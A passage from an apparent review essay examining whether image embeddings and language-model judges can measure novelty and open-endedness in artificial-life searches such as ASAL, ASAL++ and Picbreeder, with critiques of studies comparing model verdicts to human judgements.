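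The results were weaker for more complex drawings. In the second experiment, people saw a shape from a set of 68 and then had to find it among six options. Predictions based on distances in a small version of the image model DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.54 with the time people took. When Pajot and colleagues added the length of the shortest program that draws the shape, the correlation rose to 0.71, against a ceiling of 0.90. Formal description length therefore captured something about human perception that the embedding missed, even though it did badly as a measure of interest.

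The third experiment required matching a photograph with a cartoon made from a few basic shapes, such as a fish drawn as an ellipse and a triangle. People recognise such drawings at once, so Pajot and colleagues assumed that a person would always rank the correct one first out of 24. The best network gave it an average rank of 2.2, which is impressive but short of the assumed human result. The shortfall matters because a viewer uses a similar skill when a cluster of dots in Particle Life looks like a caterpillar.

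In the first two experiments, the amount of training data mattered more than the size or design of the network, which is some reason to expect newer models to do better on simulations. But Pajot and colleagues used whichever layer of each network best matched people. For transformers trained on images and text, the type of model that includes ASAL's version of CLIP, this was usually a middle layer. ASAL uses the final embedding, so these correlations may overstate how well it would match people.

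### Texture and the meaning of likeness

Image models can also rely on cues that people would ignore. Pajot and colleagues cite research showing that convolutional networks, an older design, rely more on texture than on shape, while transformers rely more on shape. Even so, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a transformer trained to classify images placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Asked to pick the odd one out of a lizard, a plant and a dog, such a model might pick the dog, while most people would probably pick the plant. *MAME*, which used human feedback to explore which image changes people notice, found that models resemble people in high-level features but differ in low-level processing.

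Suppose one cellular automaton rule fills the screen with a stationary texture that slowly coarsens, while another produces a moving creature that starts to divide. A model sensitive to texture could give the first a higher novelty score, because the coarsening affects every part of the image and the division affects only a few cells. A defender of the model could reply that texture is sometimes what matters, as when a uniform soup develops stripes.

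People don't have a single sense of likeness for a model to copy, and whether texture should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. Someone studying how bodies form in Lenia might care about shape but not colour, while someone studying competition between species might need colour to tell them apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context, and that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures. An embedding model applies the same measure of likeness to every project unless the researcher adjusts it.

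### Likeness is not interest

Even an embedding space that perfectly matched human similarity judgements would measure only how different two frames look. Kumar and colleagues repeat the point that something must be novel to be interesting, but novelty isn't enough. A simulation that cycled through unrelated shapes could keep producing frames that people call different, but viewers might still lose interest within minutes.

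A person's sense of what is new also changes as they watch. After an hour of Lenia, a viewer may no longer find another glowing ring new, but may have learned to notice small differences in how the rings move. CLIP's embeddings are fixed, so they only partly fill the role of the learning observer that Hughes and colleagues describe.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which vision-language models chose which images to breed in a copy of Picbreeder. The visual variety of the results, measured with an AligNet model, was 0.614 for the standard version of the system and 0.612 for random selection. Either the models chose no better than chance, or the measure could not detect what their choices added. On another measure, how closely the images resemble a list of known objects, the models scored 0.087 and random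 selection scored 0.080, which suggests that the models' choices had some effect that the visual variety measure missed.

The defence of ASAL is that measuring novelty in a good embedding space at least removes obvious false positives such as static. Novelty would then be a first filter, and a person would choose among the worlds that pass.

### Life unlike any we know

Artificial life researchers set out to study life as it could be, and a model trained on pictures from Earth may be poor at evaluating it. The problem is clearest when a researcher searches with a prompt such as "a caterpillar", which rewards resemblance to a known animal. The novelty and diversity objectives don't require such resemblance, but they do require the model to distinguish unfamiliar forms from one another. A model trained on few such forms might give many of them similar embeddings, as abstract patterns.

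Agreement between models does not answer this objection. Huh and colleagues point out that AI researchers often aim to imitate human reasoning and performance, so models may be converging on human-like representations even though other kinds of intelligence are possible. Koepke and colleagues make a similar point using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick senses gradients of heat and a bat senses echoes, so either would divide up the same environment differently from a person.

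Supporters can reply that human researchers have the same bias. A model that shared their blind spots could still examine millions more runs than they could. This is a good defence of ASAL as a way to save labour, but a weaker one of any claim to have mapped everything a substrate can do. Both a human viewer and the model would miss a pattern that copies itself while looking like static, although a formula that counts copies might find it.

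Researchers could also use a network trained only on images of the simulation itself, as some earlier searches of Lenia did. Such a network has not seen animals or plants, so it cannot compare the simulation's patterns with them. Kumar and colleagues object that these images may be too uniform to teach a network human-like distinctions. A researcher who wants less human bias may therefore have to accept a score that is harder to relate to what people find interesting.

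## Do the artificial-life results show that the score tracks open-endedness?

Evidence from photographs and drawings can only suggest how CLIP will handle a cellular automaton. A more direct test is to score artificial worlds and compare the scores with what people know about them. The Game of Life is the obvious candidate because enthusiasts have explored it since 1970 and found a great deal in it.

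### One known example

When Kumar and colleagues scored every life-like rule for novelty, the Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, or about 13,100 rules. A score unrelated to open-endedness would put it there one time in twenty, so the result is some evidence for the score. But the Game of Life is only one example, and the researchers knew of it in advance. They chose nearest-neighbour novelty over a variance-based formula after early experiments, and if the Game of Life's rank influenced that choice, the result is weaker evidence.

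A crude score could also have passed this test. Suppose 90% of the rules freeze, die out or dissolve into noise, and a score puts all of these at the bottom and ranks the rest at random. The Game of Life would then have an even chance of reaching the top 5%. So we can't tell from its rank whether the score distinguishes the best rules from the merely active ones. A crude filter would still save labour, because watching the 13,100 rules in the top 5% for a minute each takes about nine days, compared with 182 days for all of them.

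The Game of Life's high rank may not show that the score tracks open-endedness. It may have ranked well just because its random starts take a long time to settle into debris. Those starts also left out the patterns enthusiasts designed by hand, which include many of the most admired. A low rank would have counted against the score, but it would have been hard to interpret too. It could have meant that distances in CLIP's space don't match human ideas of novelty, or that random starts on a small grid don't show what people value in the Game of Life. A supporter could have chosen the second explanation and kept the score.

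Sakana AI announced that the search had found rules "more open-ended and expressive" than the Game of Life, but the ranking shows only that those rules had higher novelty scores over 2,048 steps. The company adds that people have found spaceships and computers in the Game of Life, and invites readers to imagine what the new rules might contain, but finding out would require exploring them.

Two of the plots that Kumar and colleagues present are partly circular as further support for the score, because the plots show CLIP embeddings and the scores also come from CLIP embeddings. Neither plot tests whether a person would agree with the scores. The first shows that the highest-scoring rules lie close together on a map of all the rules. The second shows that a rule they found by searching with CLIP moves further through CLIP's embedding space than the Game of Life does, while a rule they found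 by searching with pixels converges.

Twenty well-known rules, chosen before anyone looked at their scores, would make a much better test than one. They could include HighLife (B36/S23), which has a pattern that copies itself. Kumar has published the scores from the whole sweep, so anyone can look up how these rules scored.

### Scores and self-replication

*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* reports a near-zero correlation between novelty scores and self-replication. The estimate is precise because the paper tested so many rules that even a correlation of 0.005 would have been distinguishable from chance.

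However, the labels for which rules replicate are unreliable. The census ran each rule for 256 steps from two random starts and marked 7.69% of the rules as replicating. A later check ran 2,500 of the rules marked as non-replicating for 512 steps, and the same criterion marked 66% of them as replicating. Labels that depend so heavily on run length could hide a modest relationship between the score and replication. Self-replication is also different from open-endedness, since a rule that fills the grid with copies of one shape soon stops producing anything new. The result is a good reason not to expect self-replication from a rule with a high score, but it is weak evidence about whether the score tracks open-endedness.

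### Judgements by eye

Kumar and colleagues saw the speed of a Lenia world's embedding level off. This is a useful basic check on CLIP, because a measure that kept detecting new developments in a static world would be worthless. But the result comes from one run, and the researchers judged by eye when the change had stopped. The pixel difference between successive frames would also fall to zero if the world froze completely. A creature that glides without changing shape would be a harder test, because its pixels keep changing while a viewer sees nothing new.

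To test whether the choice of model mattered, Kumar and colleagues repeated their search for diverse Lenia and Boids worlds with DINOv2 and with a pixel-based representation. Judging by eye, they found CLIP slightly better than DINOv2, and both better than pixels. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained differently but gave similar results, which suggests that the results don't depend on a quirk of CLIP. Pixels are a weak baseline, however, because two frames of static look alike but differ in many pixels. A network trained only on images of the simulation would have been a stronger baseline.

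The comparison isn't quantified, and a fair measure would be hard to find, since a collection selected for variety in CLIP's space will tend to score well on variety in that space. People could instead have judged the collections without knowing which representation had produced each one, but the 2024 paper reports no study in which people rated the worlds. The abstract of the 2025 journal version doesn't mention one either, although it says that the method measures things "in a human-aligned way".

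### ASAL++

In 2025, Baid and colleagues extended the method to produce a series of worlds in ASAL++. A person supplies the first prompt and Gemma-3 supplies the later ones. Each round uses 2,000 optimisation steps to search for a matching Lenia world, starting from the best parameters so far. The target is either the newest prompt alone (single targets) or the whole list of prompts in order (accumulated targets).

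Baid and colleagues ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts. They searched for worlds that matched the prompts and used the novelty score only to evaluate those worlds. The table shows how much the score changed between the first round and the last.

| Starting prompt | Change with single targets | Change with accumulated targets |
|---|---|---|
| a pepperoni pizza | 0.0168 | 0.018 |
| a slime mould | −0.002 | 0.002 |
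| a flower | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| the garden of eden | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| an extraterrestrial life | 0.027 | −0.0001 |
| a monkey | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| a caterpillar | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| a microbe | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| a fungus | 0.004 | −0.020 |
| Mean | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

Baid and colleagues conclude that the single-target version produces more diversity than ASAL alone, while the accumulated version produces about the same amount. The first conclusion is weakly supported. The margin over ASAL is 0.004, which equals the standard error of the nine changes, and with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for the single-target mean runs from just below zero to about 0.019.

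The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of optimisation. The first round, used as the baseline, had 2,000 steps, while the last world came after 16,000. Baid and colleagues report that longer optimisation often produced better matches and fewer worlds that vanished, so it might also raise the novelty score. Running ASAL for 16,000 steps on the original prompt would show how much Gemma-3's new prompts added.

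### What a change of 0.009 means to a viewer

Suppose a world's score rises from 0.047 to 0.056. If every frame contributes equally, each frame is now 19.3 degrees from the most similar earlier frame instead of 17.6. With eight sampled frames, the same rise could also come from one frame moving from 17.6 to about 27 degrees while the others stayed the same. A viewer might notice that sudden change but miss a slightly faster drift, although both raise the score equally. Baid and colleagues didn't ask viewers to compare the worlds, so nobody knows whether a rise of 0.009 is visible. The rise is also not much larger than the normal variation between rounds, since the standard deviation of the score within a single-target run was between 0.002 and 0.010.

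A world's novelty score can even rise when its pattern dies out, as happened permanently in some of the ASAL++ worlds. Suppose a steadily changing world scores 0.05 over eight frames, with each frame after the first contributing equally. A second world has the same first four frames, but its fifth is blank and has a similarity of 0.75 (an invented but moderate value) to the earlier frame it most resembles. The last three frames are also blank, so they add nothing. The second world scores 0.057, and the increase of 0.007 is equal to most of the average gain in the single-target runs.

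Patterns in Lenia often vanish. When Plantec and colleagues tried the same random settings in Lenia and Flow-Lenia, Lenia mostly produced empty or exploding patterns, while Flow-Lenia mostly produced compact ones. Patterns can't vanish in Flow-Lenia, but Baid and colleagues saw nothing interesting in their early experiments using ASAL++ on it.

The prompts also became repetitive in the accumulated run that began with "a flower", where Gemma-3 generated "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Each request includes the earlier prompts, which probably makes repetition more likely. Each new prompt has less influence as the list grows, since the eighth counts for only an eighth of the average match. For both reasons, successive worlds came to look alike.

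Gemma-3's prompts also drifted towards biology. After "a pepperoni pizza" it generated "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data associate Lenia with biology, but the wording of their instructions is a simpler explanation. In the instruction for accumulated targets, they describe an "artificial life simulation", call past prompts "ecological niches" and ask for "interesting lifelike behaviour". Rewording that instruction in neutral terms would be an easy way to distinguish the two explanations.

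The most visible changes in ASAL++ happen between rounds, and this score doesn't measure them. In the single-target run that began with "an extraterrestrial life", a purple glider had disappeared by the second round, and later worlds looked nothing like the earlier ones. Baid and colleagues suggest adding other measures, such as those Michel and colleagues used in Flow-Lenia.

### Checking against other measures

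*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) combined an embedding score with other statistics and checked the results with separate formulas. In its worlds, several neural networks keep learning while competing for territory on a shared grid. The search keeps 30 worlds and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of better ones. A world scores higher when its images are far from those of the other worlds in DINOv2's embedding space, and when its territorial history is unusual. That history includes the share of the grid each network held and how quickly that share changed.

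Over 500 rounds, the worlds' average score fell, then rose steadily. Berdica and colleagues describe spirals, gliders and clusters that sent out colonies. They report that several networks coexisted in every frame, so no single network took over. They also calculated "effective complexity", which multiplies the grid's entropy by the fraction of its length that compression saves. It averaged 0.21, compared with zero for both perfect order and pure noise.

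This check excludes frozen worlds and random noise, but not every dull picture. If coin flips set the top half of a two-colour grid and the bottom half is empty, a quarter of the cells are live, so the entropy is 0.81 bits per cell. Compression can save about half the length, which gives an effective complexity of about 0.4, nearly twice the reported average. Berdica and colleagues don't give this measure for their two comparison methods, random search and fixed settings, and they don't report a search without DINOv2, so it is hard to tell how much the embedding score contributed. They warn that DINOv2 may bring "anthropocentric, natural-image biases" into the definition of novelty.

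### Can pictures show emergence?

Suppose someone records a run of the Game of Life and writes a second program that plays back the frames. Both programs produce the same images, so CLIP gives them the same embeddings, and any score calculated from those embeddings is the same too. But the gliders in the first program arise from a rule about neighbours, while no cell in the second affects any other. Emergence depends on how large-scale behaviour arises from local rules, so a score calculated from images alone can't establish it. The objection is weaker for open-endedness, because the definition from Hughes and colleagues refers only to artifacts and an observer. Under that definition, a recording can be as novel and learnable as the original for as long as it lasts.

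Kumar and colleagues recommend substrates that build in as little information as possible while still allowing a wide range of behaviour, because a substrate of free pixels could store any video. With so little built in, the search has nowhere to store the result. A life-like rule has 18 bits and the starting grid has 4,096, while a run of 2,048 steps contains about 8.4 million cell values, so almost everything in the run must come from applying the rule. The search can't tailor the starting grid either, because each one is random. Particle Life is similarly restricted, with 42 numbers governing 5,000 particles that start in random positions.

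Lenia gives the search more room to draw the target itself. Of its 3,117 parameters, 3,072 set the starting pattern, which is effectively a colour picture 32 cells wide and 32 high. A search for "a caterpillar" could in principle start with a rough drawing of one and find settings that preserve it for 256 steps. Such a stable pattern would still be an achievement, but the search would have supplied the caterpillar's shape. Training can make neural cellular automata grow any chosen structure from a single cell, so even a local rule can store a picture. A restricted substrate guarantees only that the rule produced the behaviour. Many life-like rules produce static, so a researcher still needs a way to recognise organisation.

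Interfering with a world is a better test than watching it, because a recording doesn't show how the world would respond to a change. Kumar and colleagues trained a neural cellular automaton on a sequence of prompts, then ran it from a different starting state, and it still followed the sequence. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* applies a stricter test to 978 rules. It places a copying pattern alone on an empty grid, checks that the pattern still copies itself, and then deletes one cell and runs the rule again. In 203 of the rules, at least half of the deletions prevented copying, which is direct evidence that the pattern's structure causes the copying.

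Akhtyrchenko and colleagues search using their formula for local motion rather than pictures. A recording of the cell states would get the same value as the original run, but they also intervene in the worlds. For example, they restart a world from the same state with different random events and measure how far the futures diverge. They planned to test whether their worlds were as ecologically rich as those found using neural-network scores, but found no workable way to measure this.

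### Colours, starting states and sampled frames

Life-like rules offer a simple test of how much a score depends on the rendering. Swapping live and dead cells turns a rule into its negative, which produces the same behaviour with the two states reversed. The negative of the Game of Life is B0123478/S01234678. Only 512 rules are their own negatives, and the others form 130,816 pairs. A score that measures behaviour should be the same for both rules in a pair if their starting grids are also negatives of each other.

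The ASAL sweep doesn't provide this comparison, because every run starts with between 5% and 40% of cells live. Starting the negative of the Game of Life this way is equivalent to starting the ordinary game with 60% to 95% of cells live. At 80%, overcrowding leaves only about 1% of cells alive after one step. The two rules could therefore get very different scores even though one is the other with its colours swapped. If a researcher reran each pair with colour-swapped starts, any remaining difference in score would come from how CLIP handles black and white.

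Sampling can hide flashing that a viewer could hardly miss. In a quarter of all life-like rules, a dead cell with no live neighbours comes alive and a live cell with eight live neighbours dies, so empty areas flash on and off at every step. Frames taken 64 steps apart don't show this. If they were taken 63 steps apart, an empty area would alternate between black and white from one frame to the next. The second frame would look very different from the first, which would raise the score even though the world was the same.

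## How far do a model's verdicts agree with people's?

Unlike an embedding model, a generative model takes instructions, such as to ignore colour. This is useful only if its answers resemble people's. The most direct comparison on evolved artificial creatures involves just nine people, so most of the evidence comes from text.

A model can give its verdict as a rating, a pairwise choice or a yes-or-no answer. Rating 30 worlds from 1 to 5 takes only 30 calls to the model, but many of the worlds may get the same score. Pairwise choices don't need a scale, but comparing every pair of 30 worlds would take 435 calls, so a search usually compares only a sample of pairs. A yes-or-no answer is the easiest to use as a filter. The model judges whether a new world is interestingly different from those already found, and how strictly it judges depends on how the researcher words the question.

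### Where the idea came from

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to decide which tasks an AI agent should learn next. They cited Goodhart's law as a reason not to rely on formulas for interestingness. They argued that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting from the huge amount of text people have written.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that only changed a number, such as "collect 7 wood", plus 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The language model GPT-3 received a list of the tasks the agent already did well and classified the others as interesting or boring. The program then made the tasks classified as boring a thousand times less likely to come up in training. Agents trained this way learned 14 of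 the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when the program chose tasks only by how fast the agent was improving, and 3 when it chose them at random.

To check GPT-3's judgements of which tasks were interesting, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an "oracle" that applied their own. The agents did about equally well with either. GPT-3 could therefore recognise what the researchers meant by boring, but few people would dispute that collecting seven pieces of wood is a dull variation on collecting one, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would agree with other people on harder cases. The agent also had no incentive to game GPT-3's judgements, because the list of tasks was fixed and the agent earned its reward by completing them.

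*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model invents a task for a simulated robot and writes the code for its world. A model then judges whether the task is interestingly new compared with the most similar ones in an archive. If it isn't, the program discards it and tries again. In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, while the judge rejected only one. The judge can have had little effect there, so the instruction to propose interesting tasks probably mattered more.

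Faldor and colleagues measured progress with Enhanced POET's count of solved challenges, but counted a new task only if a model also judged it interesting. The full system scored significantly higher than a version with no requirement to produce interesting tasks. This result is partly circular, because a model's judgement of what is interesting shapes both the tasks and the score. The full system's tasks were also more varied in a text-embedding space, a measure that doesn't require a verdict on whether they are interesting.

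The team asked 50 people whether a robot had completed its task, and their answers agreed with those of a checking program 72.7% of the time. This figure isn't evidence that people and models agree about what is interesting. A language model wrote the program's code, which the team used because vision-language models weren't accurate enough in preliminary tests to judge even task completion.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's ratings of creative texts with people's. Its search evolves texts, sorts them into categories and keeps those the model rates highest in each. People rated a sample of the texts it kept, and generally gave higher ratings to those the model had scored higher. The search had already selected these texts by the model's score, so the relationship held under at least some optimisation. But the plotted human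 ratings are averages over ranges of model scores, and these averages can rise with the model's score even if the model and a person often disagree about which of two texts is better.

### A search for adorable robots

In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) used a vision-language model to make choices in an artificial-life search and had people make some of the same choices. Their "animats" are soft robots built on a 7-by-7 grid of blocks. Each block is empty, rigid, soft or an actuator, which rhythmically stretches and shrinks in one direction. A robot's genes set the type of each block and the timing of each actuator.

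For each comparison, the program drew four snapshots of each robot in a row and stacked the two rows in one picture. It made both robots red so that the colours of the blocks couldn't affect the choice. The judge was a compressed version of Gemma-3-12b running on a desktop graphics card, from the same family as the model that writes the prompts in ASAL++. It had to describe the shapes and how they changed, define a word such as "adorably", choose the robot that moved more in that way, and give its main criterion in one word.

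Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position. The program therefore repeated each comparison with the rows swapped, and accepted a choice only if the model picked the same robot both times. This check rejects every choice from a model that always answers "top", but it doesn't test whether the choices are good. A model that answered at random would pass half the time, and one that consistently preferred the wrong feature would always pass.

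Miyazaki and colleagues ran the search five times for each of five words. Each run had 30 robots and lasted 50 generations, with robots paired at random and the winners becoming parents. The robots' genes became much more alike than under random selection, so the verdicts did steer evolution. When the same model compared robots from the first and last generations, it chose the later ones more often for every word. But for "adorably" and "solemnly", it contradicted itself after swapping the two robots almost as often as it chose the later one.

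The search for "weirdly" produced bodies with slits that opened and closed, while "solemnly" produced nearly square bodies with hollow interiors. The robots for "dynamically" looked much like those for "weirdly", and the robots for "motionlessly" much like those for "solemnly". Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that the model breaks each word down into criteria of its own. But four snapshots may show little except how much a body changes shape, in which case different words would end up selecting for large or small changes. The model's stated criteria may not settle this, because its most frequent criterion for "weirdly" was "disjunction", although the prompt specified that the robot never splits.

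Nine students each guided one run for one word, making 30 choices in each of 20 generations. In the first generation, they chose between the same pairs of robots as the model. The table shows how often each student and the model chose the same robot.

| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adorably | 43.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| weirdly | 76.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 62.2% |
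| solemnly | 50.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 55.6% |

Chance agreement is 50%. With 30 pairs per run, random guessing would score between 33% and 67% about 95% of the time, and only one of the nine runs falls outside that range. Over all nine runs, the model and the students agreed on 145 of 270 pairs, or 54%, which could easily be chance. The mean for "weirdly" would be statistically significant by itself, but not after correcting for the three words tested.

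The study also doesn't measure how much people disagree with one another, because no two students judged the same pairs. The model's 62% for "weirdly" would be as good as another person's if two people would agree on only 60% of the pairs, but bad if they would agree on 90%. The study doesn't show how often a student would choose differently if shown the same pair again.

Language may explain some of the disagreement. The model worked in English and wrote its own definition of each word, while the students worked in Japanese and their instructions defined "adorably" roughly as "charming enough to inspire affection or joy".

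### Similar robots from different choices

After 20 generations, the robots bred by the students had a lot in common with those bred by the model. For "weirdly", both sets had bodies that opened or spread widely. For "solemnly", both were nearly square. For "adorably", some of the model's robots had legs and walked, while some of the students' robots looked like animal faces or moved like small animals.

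Two judges can push a population in the same direction even if they agree only slightly more often than chance, because selection accumulates small preferences. Suppose half the robots in a population have wide bodies, and a model and a person each pick a wide robot over a narrow one 60% of the time, independently of each other. They would agree on only 52% of these pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if the winner of each random pairing becomes a parent, either judge's choices would raise the share of wide robots from 50% to 55% in one generation and to about 99% in 20, ignoring mutation and luck.

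Selection amplifies a model's preferences, including those people don't share. The model's solemn robots were often hollow, while two of the three students who bred solemn robots said they had looked for bodies without gaps. A slight preference for hollow shapes would be hard to see in a single choice, but it can determine what a population looks like after 20 generations.

The resemblance could also have causes other than the judges. Both searches started from the same robots, so their results may have inherited some shared features. The bodies must also fit on a small grid and stay in one piece, which limits how different they can be. To find out how much of the similarity came from the judges, researchers could breed the same starting populations by random selection and have people compare the results without knowing which search produced them.

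Miyazaki and colleagues based their comparison on their own inspection and on a map of the robots, which they made by having Gemma-3 describe each robot and converting the descriptions into embeddings. Since Gemma-3 was also the judge, any difference it tends to miss would be absent from the map too. The researchers call the human experiment an initial comparison and warn that another model or prompt could produce different robots. Still, the students generally grew more tired over the 600 choices, which is a good practical reason to want an automatic judge.

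### Experts and judges on research questions

Larger tests exist for text, because researchers often use language models to judge whether a story or a scientific idea is new. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind recent computer-science papers. They then gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work each paper had built on and asked it for five new questions. For 50 cases, two human experts and two language models judged whether the original question or the best of the five was less obvious.

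One expert preferred the original question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%, while the two models preferred the generated question in 82% and 52%. The experts gave the same answer as each other (original, generated or tie) in 60% of cases, but an expert and a model agreed in only 22% to 40%. The experts, who didn't know which question came from GPT-5.5, found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers.

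Part of the models' preference for the generated questions may come from comparing five attempts with each original. If all six questions were equally good and the scores differed only by luck, one of the five would score highest in five cases out of six. That advantage doesn't explain why the experts preferred the original. The way the questions were presented also mattered. Both models rated GPT-5.5's best attempt as less obvious than the original in 27% of cases when they scored questions one at a time, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

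A score based on embedding distance would have repeated the models' mistake. The generated questions were, on average, further from the earlier papers than the originals were, so they would have scored as more novel. A model's verdict and an embedding score can therefore agree while both differ from people's judgments.

### Comparing methods and comparing single answers

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of novelty score on 58,090 answers that three language models gave to prompts from four collections. The models used five methods that varied in how strongly they encouraged unusual answers. A Gemini model rated each answer's novelty from 1 to 5 relative to ten ordinary answers to the same prompt, and an embedding model measured its distance to the nearest of those ten.

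When the two scores were averaged within each of the 60 combinations of language model, collection and method, their correlation was 0.91. Among the ten answers that one method gave to a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.38. The scores mostly agreed on which methods produced novel answers, but agreed much less on which of ten answers was the most novel.

Large gaps between the methods explain part of this difference. The judge gave ordinary answers an average novelty of 1.00 and the most novel method 3.67, and almost any sensible measure would rank those two correctly. Ten answers from one method differ much less. For the variety of a set of ten answers, the correlation was lower at first, at 0.67, but fell only to 0.57 when methods were compared on the same prompt.

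Chen and colleagues argue that random error doesn't explain the disagreement, because each score gave nearly the same averages when they split the prompts in half. This shows that the averages are stable, but single ratings could still be noisy. Separately, five judge models rated the novelty of the same 950 answers. All five agreed exactly on only 8% of the answers, but their ratings were within one point of each other on 63%. The researchers note that agreement among models shows consistency, not correctness, and they leave a comparison with human readers for future work.

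### Changing the question

A model's verdict can also depend on wording that a researcher might consider unimportant. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) paired research ideas that human reviewers had praised as original with ideas that a language model had written in a single attempt. One prompt said that reviewers at a leading conference had found only one of the two ideas novel, and asked which one. Another prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers.

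With GPT-5.4 as the judge, leaving the reviewers out of the prompt changed the verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered accuracy by 52.6 percentage points. Each verdict combined six answers, three with the pair in each order, so swapping positions and repeating the question gave little protection against a change in wording. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts are not quite equivalent, but a researcher could reasonably have chosen either.

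Accuracy in this test depends on the assumption that the praised human ideas really were more novel. As a check, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from, and chose the human idea every time. The researchers had selected 25 of those pairs because the strongest judge got them wrong. The instability doesn't depend on the assumption, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

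No simple remedy worked reliably. Reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered performance by at most 7 points and sometimes improved it, so more reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem. Giving the judges related papers improved some by up to 16 points but made others worse. When Sternlicht and colleagues used the judges to compare two idea-generating systems, changing the prompt reversed or altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

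### Tests that need no human ratings

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, avoid the need for a correct novelty score. They change the earlier papers with which a system compares a new one, and check whether its score moves in the right direction. If $s(P,C)$ is the novelty of paper $P$ relative to a pool $C$, for example, adding a copy of $P$ to the pool should lower it:

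$$s(P,\,C\cup\{P\})<s(P,\,C)$$

The table shows how often three systems passed four of these tests. The first system measures the embedding distance to the nearest earlier paper. The other two use language models. The AI Scientist judge searches the literature and decides whether an idea is novel, and RAG-Novelty rates a paper from 1 to 10 using retrieved papers. An unchanged score counts as a failure.

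| Change to the earlier papers | Expected novelty | Embedding distance | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | lower | 100% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | lower | 99% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims among them | lower | 66% | 50% | 24% |
| Replace them with papers from a distant field | higher | 100% | 89% | 29% |

The simple distance score did best on all four tests, but it often missed real predecessors. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that undermined a new paper's claim to originality. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered the score in only 25% of these cases. The score can change only if the added paper becomes the nearest neighbour, and the named papers were typically the eighth nearest.

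RAG-Novelty did worst in the table, yet it agreed best with human reviewers. On a sample of papers with very high or very low novelty ratings, its scores correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, while no other system exceeded 0.18. The correlation hardly changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the information about related papers with information meant for a different paper. It disappeared among accepted papers. The system seems to have responded to how good a paper looked, which in this sample correlated with the reviewers' novelty ratings. A judge's scores can therefore correlate highly with human ratings even when the judge is measuring something else.

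### What carries over to images

The percentages from these tests don't carry over to simulations. Judging a research idea requires knowledge of the literature, while a judge of simulations can see the earlier worlds directly if the program keeps them, and so may avoid some of the mistakes made about scientific novelty. But pictures can mislead a judge in other ways. Two robots could produce the same four snapshots even if one moved smoothly and the other in jerks. In one of the human runs, a robot seemed to shrink because it had left the display area and the view had zoomed out.

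Vision-language models are probably also sensitive to wording, because they too answer a written question. They are probably also better at comparing groups than individuals. A judge might correctly report that Lenia produces more varied worlds than Boids, but be unable to pick the more novel of two similar Lenia worlds. A search within one substrate requires many choices between similar worlds. A judge could also mistake attractive colours for novelty, as RAG-Novelty seems to have done with good presentation in papers.

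The problem with static also arises in text. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* that a meaningless text is "trivially" novel when the score is its distance from everything in a model's training data. In some tests, they therefore counted only correct answers, but this wouldn't work for simulations, which have no correct answer.

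The tests from Liu and Zhai should be the easiest part to adapt. A researcher could ask a judge to rate a world's novelty against a collection of earlier worlds, then add a copy of that world to the collection and see whether the rating falls. A copy with the creature moved to another corner would replace the paraphrase, and a patchwork of earlier frames would replace the scattered claims. ASAL's embedding score automatically passes the exact-copy test. But it uses only the nearest earlier frame, so adding the eighth-nearest would leave the score unchanged, even if a person would recognise that frame as the origin of the new pattern.

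## Can models replace the people who made Picbreeder open-ended?

A vision-language model that often disagrees with people about single pairs might still lead a long search to varied and interesting results. Picbreeder offers a way to test this because it has a record of what people found in such a search. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and had models make the choices instead of people.

### How people bred the pictures

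The Picbreeder website opened in August 2007. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more, and got 15 new ones that were altered copies or crosses of those picked. Visitors could repeat this as often as they liked, then publish a picture for anyone else to continue breeding. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that 88% of the images published in the first three years descended from another published image. The average image took about 20 generations in its own session and 151 including those of its ancestors. A single user usually gets tired after 10 to 20 generations, so one person working alone could have bred few of these pictures.

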